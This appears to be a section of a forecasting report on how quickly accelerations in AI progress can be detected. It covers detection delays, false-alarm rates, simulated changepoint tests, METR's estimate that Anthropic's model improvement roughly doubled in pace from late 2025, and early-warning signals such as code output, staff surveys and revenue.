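With plentiful data, a forecaster might notice a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two or three months, but only with a method that often raises false alarms. Detection has taken much longer on real records. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has been faster since October 2025, but did not publish that finding until November 2026.

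### Delay and false alarms

Suppose a capability index has been rising by 14 points a year, and the forecaster knows this old trend line exactly. A new reading arrives every two months, and its error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The simplest alarm goes off whenever a reading is more than a chosen distance above the line.

Now compare a level jump of 7 points with a doubling of the pace to 28 points a year. After six months, either change has put the index 7 points above the old line, and from then on the doubled pace has the larger effect. The table shows the chance that the alarm has gone off by a given date:

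| Months since the change | Jump, 4-point alarm | Doubled pace, 4-point alarm | Jump, 6-point alarm | Doubled pace, 6-point alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 20% | 69% | 3% |
| 4 | Over 99% | 71% | 90% | 28% |
| 6 | Over 99% | 98% | 97% | 78% |

The jump is fully visible in the first reading, but the doubled pace has added only 2.3 points by then, about the size of an ordinary error.

The 4-point alarm is faster, but it has a 24% chance of going off at least once in two years when nothing has changed, compared with 1.6% for the 6-point alarm. Methods that combine several readings, such as online changepoint detection, can do better than this simple alarm, but they also give more false alarms when set to react faster.

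Measuring the new pace takes longer than noticing a change. If the forecaster knows that the level did not jump, they can estimate the new pace from the three readings in the first six months with a standard error of 3.2 points a year. If the level might have jumped, the standard error is 8.5, and the forecaster needs about a year of readings to reduce it to 3.

### Simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their index, the basis of the ECI, could reveal an acceleration. They simulated AI models whose capability rose along a straight line that suddenly became steeper, for example at the start of 2027. A typical setup had 600 models released over ten years and 30 benchmarks that became harder at a steady rate. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores close to 0% or 100%.

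They then estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone, as they would with real data. They fitted a line with one bend to those of the frontier models, estimating the date of the bend as part of the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend, divided by the slope before it, exceeded a set threshold.

This method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when noise was moderate and every new model followed the faster trend. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

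The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference. In the simple example above, a quadrupled pace would add 7 points in two months and be as easy to see as the jump. Perhaps the bend is hard to fit until several new frontier models have come out, no matter how steep the new line is.

The method also reported accelerations in simulations with no change of pace, with a false alarm rate that averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has recently accelerated. Even if the method detected every real acceleration, an alarm would raise that chance to only 23% at the average false alarm rate. Epoch AI's summary of the work says the method could provide an early warning, but the paper recommends using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

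Real accelerations may be harder to detect than the simulated ones. The simulations had 40 to 120 new models a year, while Anthropic's trend line up to Claude Opus 4.6 had eight points. The simulated noise was also normally distributed, but three of the four tests that Ho and colleagues ran on their real data rejected a normal distribution. The method also assumes a single bend, which a gradual acceleration would not have, and Epoch AI suggests developing methods for that case.

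### Dating the 2024 acceleration

On real scores, the same method put the bend in April 2024, with a slope 1.95 times as steep afterwards. This is just below the threshold of 2, so the alarm would not have gone off even with data up to November 2025. The choice of threshold is partly responsible, because if the pace has exactly doubled, the estimated ratio is about as likely to fall below 2 as above it, however long the forecaster waits.

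A forecast that missed the change would have had only a small error at first. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models appeared, and found that the forecast for the following year was only slightly too low. They chose that date because it was the least favourable one for a straight-line forecast.

METR's time horizons show how uncertain the date of a bend can be. A reanalysis of the record-setting models repeatedly left out a random fifth of them and fitted a line with one bend to the rest. The middle half of the estimated dates fell between February and May 2024, but the 5th to 95th percentile range ran from the start of 2023 to May 2024. This range probably understates the uncertainty, because the trials share most of their data.

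A bend is hard to date because moving it changes the fit very little. If the pace rises from 8 to 15 ECI points a year, moving the bend by three months shifts the later line by less than 2 points. Epoch AI had a similar problem in its 2026 comparison of eight curves. It could establish that progress had sped up, but not which curve progress followed.

METR suspected an acceleration in its first time horizon paper, in March 2025, but had only six data points from the faster period. *METR Time Horizons*, which discusses the January 2026 update, treats that update as confirmation. If the change began in April 2024, METR took about 11 months to suspect it and 21 months to confirm it.

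### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough study of whether one developer has sped up. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

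The benchmark evidence comes from the AECI. METR's main estimate is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the result depends on how one analyses the data:

| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% interval around the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

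Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

METR's data included unreleased Anthropic models, which made a lasting change in pace look more likely than a one-off jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview could explain the data from the public models alone, as Anthropic also concluded in September, but that the internal models rule this explanation out. Adding the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

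AI progress may have both jumped and sped up. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview and found that this fitted quite well if the slope was 1.63 times as steep afterwards. A forecaster using only public models could therefore have detected the jump but missed the acceleration.

### What caused the acceleration?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR called this attribution substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on it.

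The researchers METR interviewed gave more than one explanation. One said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried many more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR treated the twelvefold productivity gain that staff reported in informal polls as very loose evidence.

Another explanation is that Anthropic may have benefited later than OpenAI from the same advance, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled its pace in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. This would fit the lower figure of 1.4 for the whole industry, since one company catching up speeds up the frontier less than it speeds up that company. METR says the gap could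 also exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The two causes lead to very different forecasts. A late gain from reasoning training would put Anthropic on a steeper but still straight line, while growing help from AI could make the line keep getting steeper.

Outsiders can't properly check METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

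### The lag when progress feeds on itself

Part of the delay came from disclosure. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher true figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

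A delay of a few months matters little if the new pace is steady, but much more if each advance speeds up the next. If the accelerating curve from the previous section, C = 1/(1 − t), is stretched so that it goes to infinity after three years, the pace of progress on a log scale is twice its starting value after 18 months, four times after 27 months, and eight times after 31.5 months.

A forecaster who learns of each change six months late hears about the first doubling with 12 months left, the fourfold pace with three months left, and the eightfold pace only after the curve ends. With a delay of 13 months, roughly the time between October 2025 and METR's report, the forecaster would hear about the first doubling with five months left and about the later changes only after the curve ends. Real progress can't become infinite, but the time left to respond could shrink in the same way.

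The statistical part of the delay should be shorter for larger accelerations. If the index rose at eight times its old pace of 14 points a year, it would be 4 points above the old trend after about two weeks. But developers would still need to finish a model, test it and tell someone the result. Access to internal models removes the wait for a public release, which is one reason METR's assessment was more informative than the public record.

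### Would inputs warn earlier?

In principle, a forecaster could get an earlier warning by watching the inputs to AI research. Running experiments and training a model take time, so a change in how researchers work should come before a change in capability scores. dprkay guesses that better algorithms for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, take three to six months longer to show up than improvements to later stages.

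Tracking training compute would not have given warning of Anthropic's acceleration, since METR ruled out compute as the cause. Compute is also hard for outsiders to observe. *over eight months of progress in two* looked for compute figures to explain the Mythos Preview jump and found no reliable estimates for recent models.

Researchers' code output did change early. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code merged per person was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began running code itself, and rose faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

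In July 2026, Kwa (2026) used the eightfold rise to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. Even if he was right, the overall pace of progress would have risen by less.

The same series would have given no warning of the 2024 acceleration. Code per person was still flat when reasoning models arrived, because that advance did not come from AI doing research. Measures of research automation can help predict only accelerations that automation causes.

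Staff surveys could also give warning, but their answers are hard to interpret. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. When asked about speed, they gave a median of three times. Also in May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the company's own staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

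Converting such answers into a pace of progress adds more uncertainty. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain for Mythos Preview in April 2026, which meant overall progress was 1.3 to 1.75 times as fast by the conversions described earlier. A forecaster who took that survey seriously could have suspected an acceleration about seven months before METR's assessment. If the same relationships hold, the twelvefold gain reported in October means progress was 1.6 times as fast on Anthropic's figures and 2.7 times as fast on Greenblatt's.

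Revenue data also arrive quickly, but they can be hard to interpret. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of the year. Todd couldn't yet tell whether AI revenue as a whole was accelerating or Anthropic was taking customers from its rivals, and suggested watching for another three to six months.

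Inputs such as spending can also give forecasters a reason to expect a slowdown while capability is still rising, which the capability curve alone can't do. According to dprkay's reading of an OpenAI graph, the 10% of its researchers who used AI most were each spending at least $7,500 a day on it by mid-August 2026, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. He argues that spending can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable.

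A Gaussian process can take code output or AI spending as an input alongside the date. But it would have to learn from past data how strongly each one affects capability and how long the effect takes to appear. So far, that data includes at most one acceleration in which AI's help with research was a major cause.
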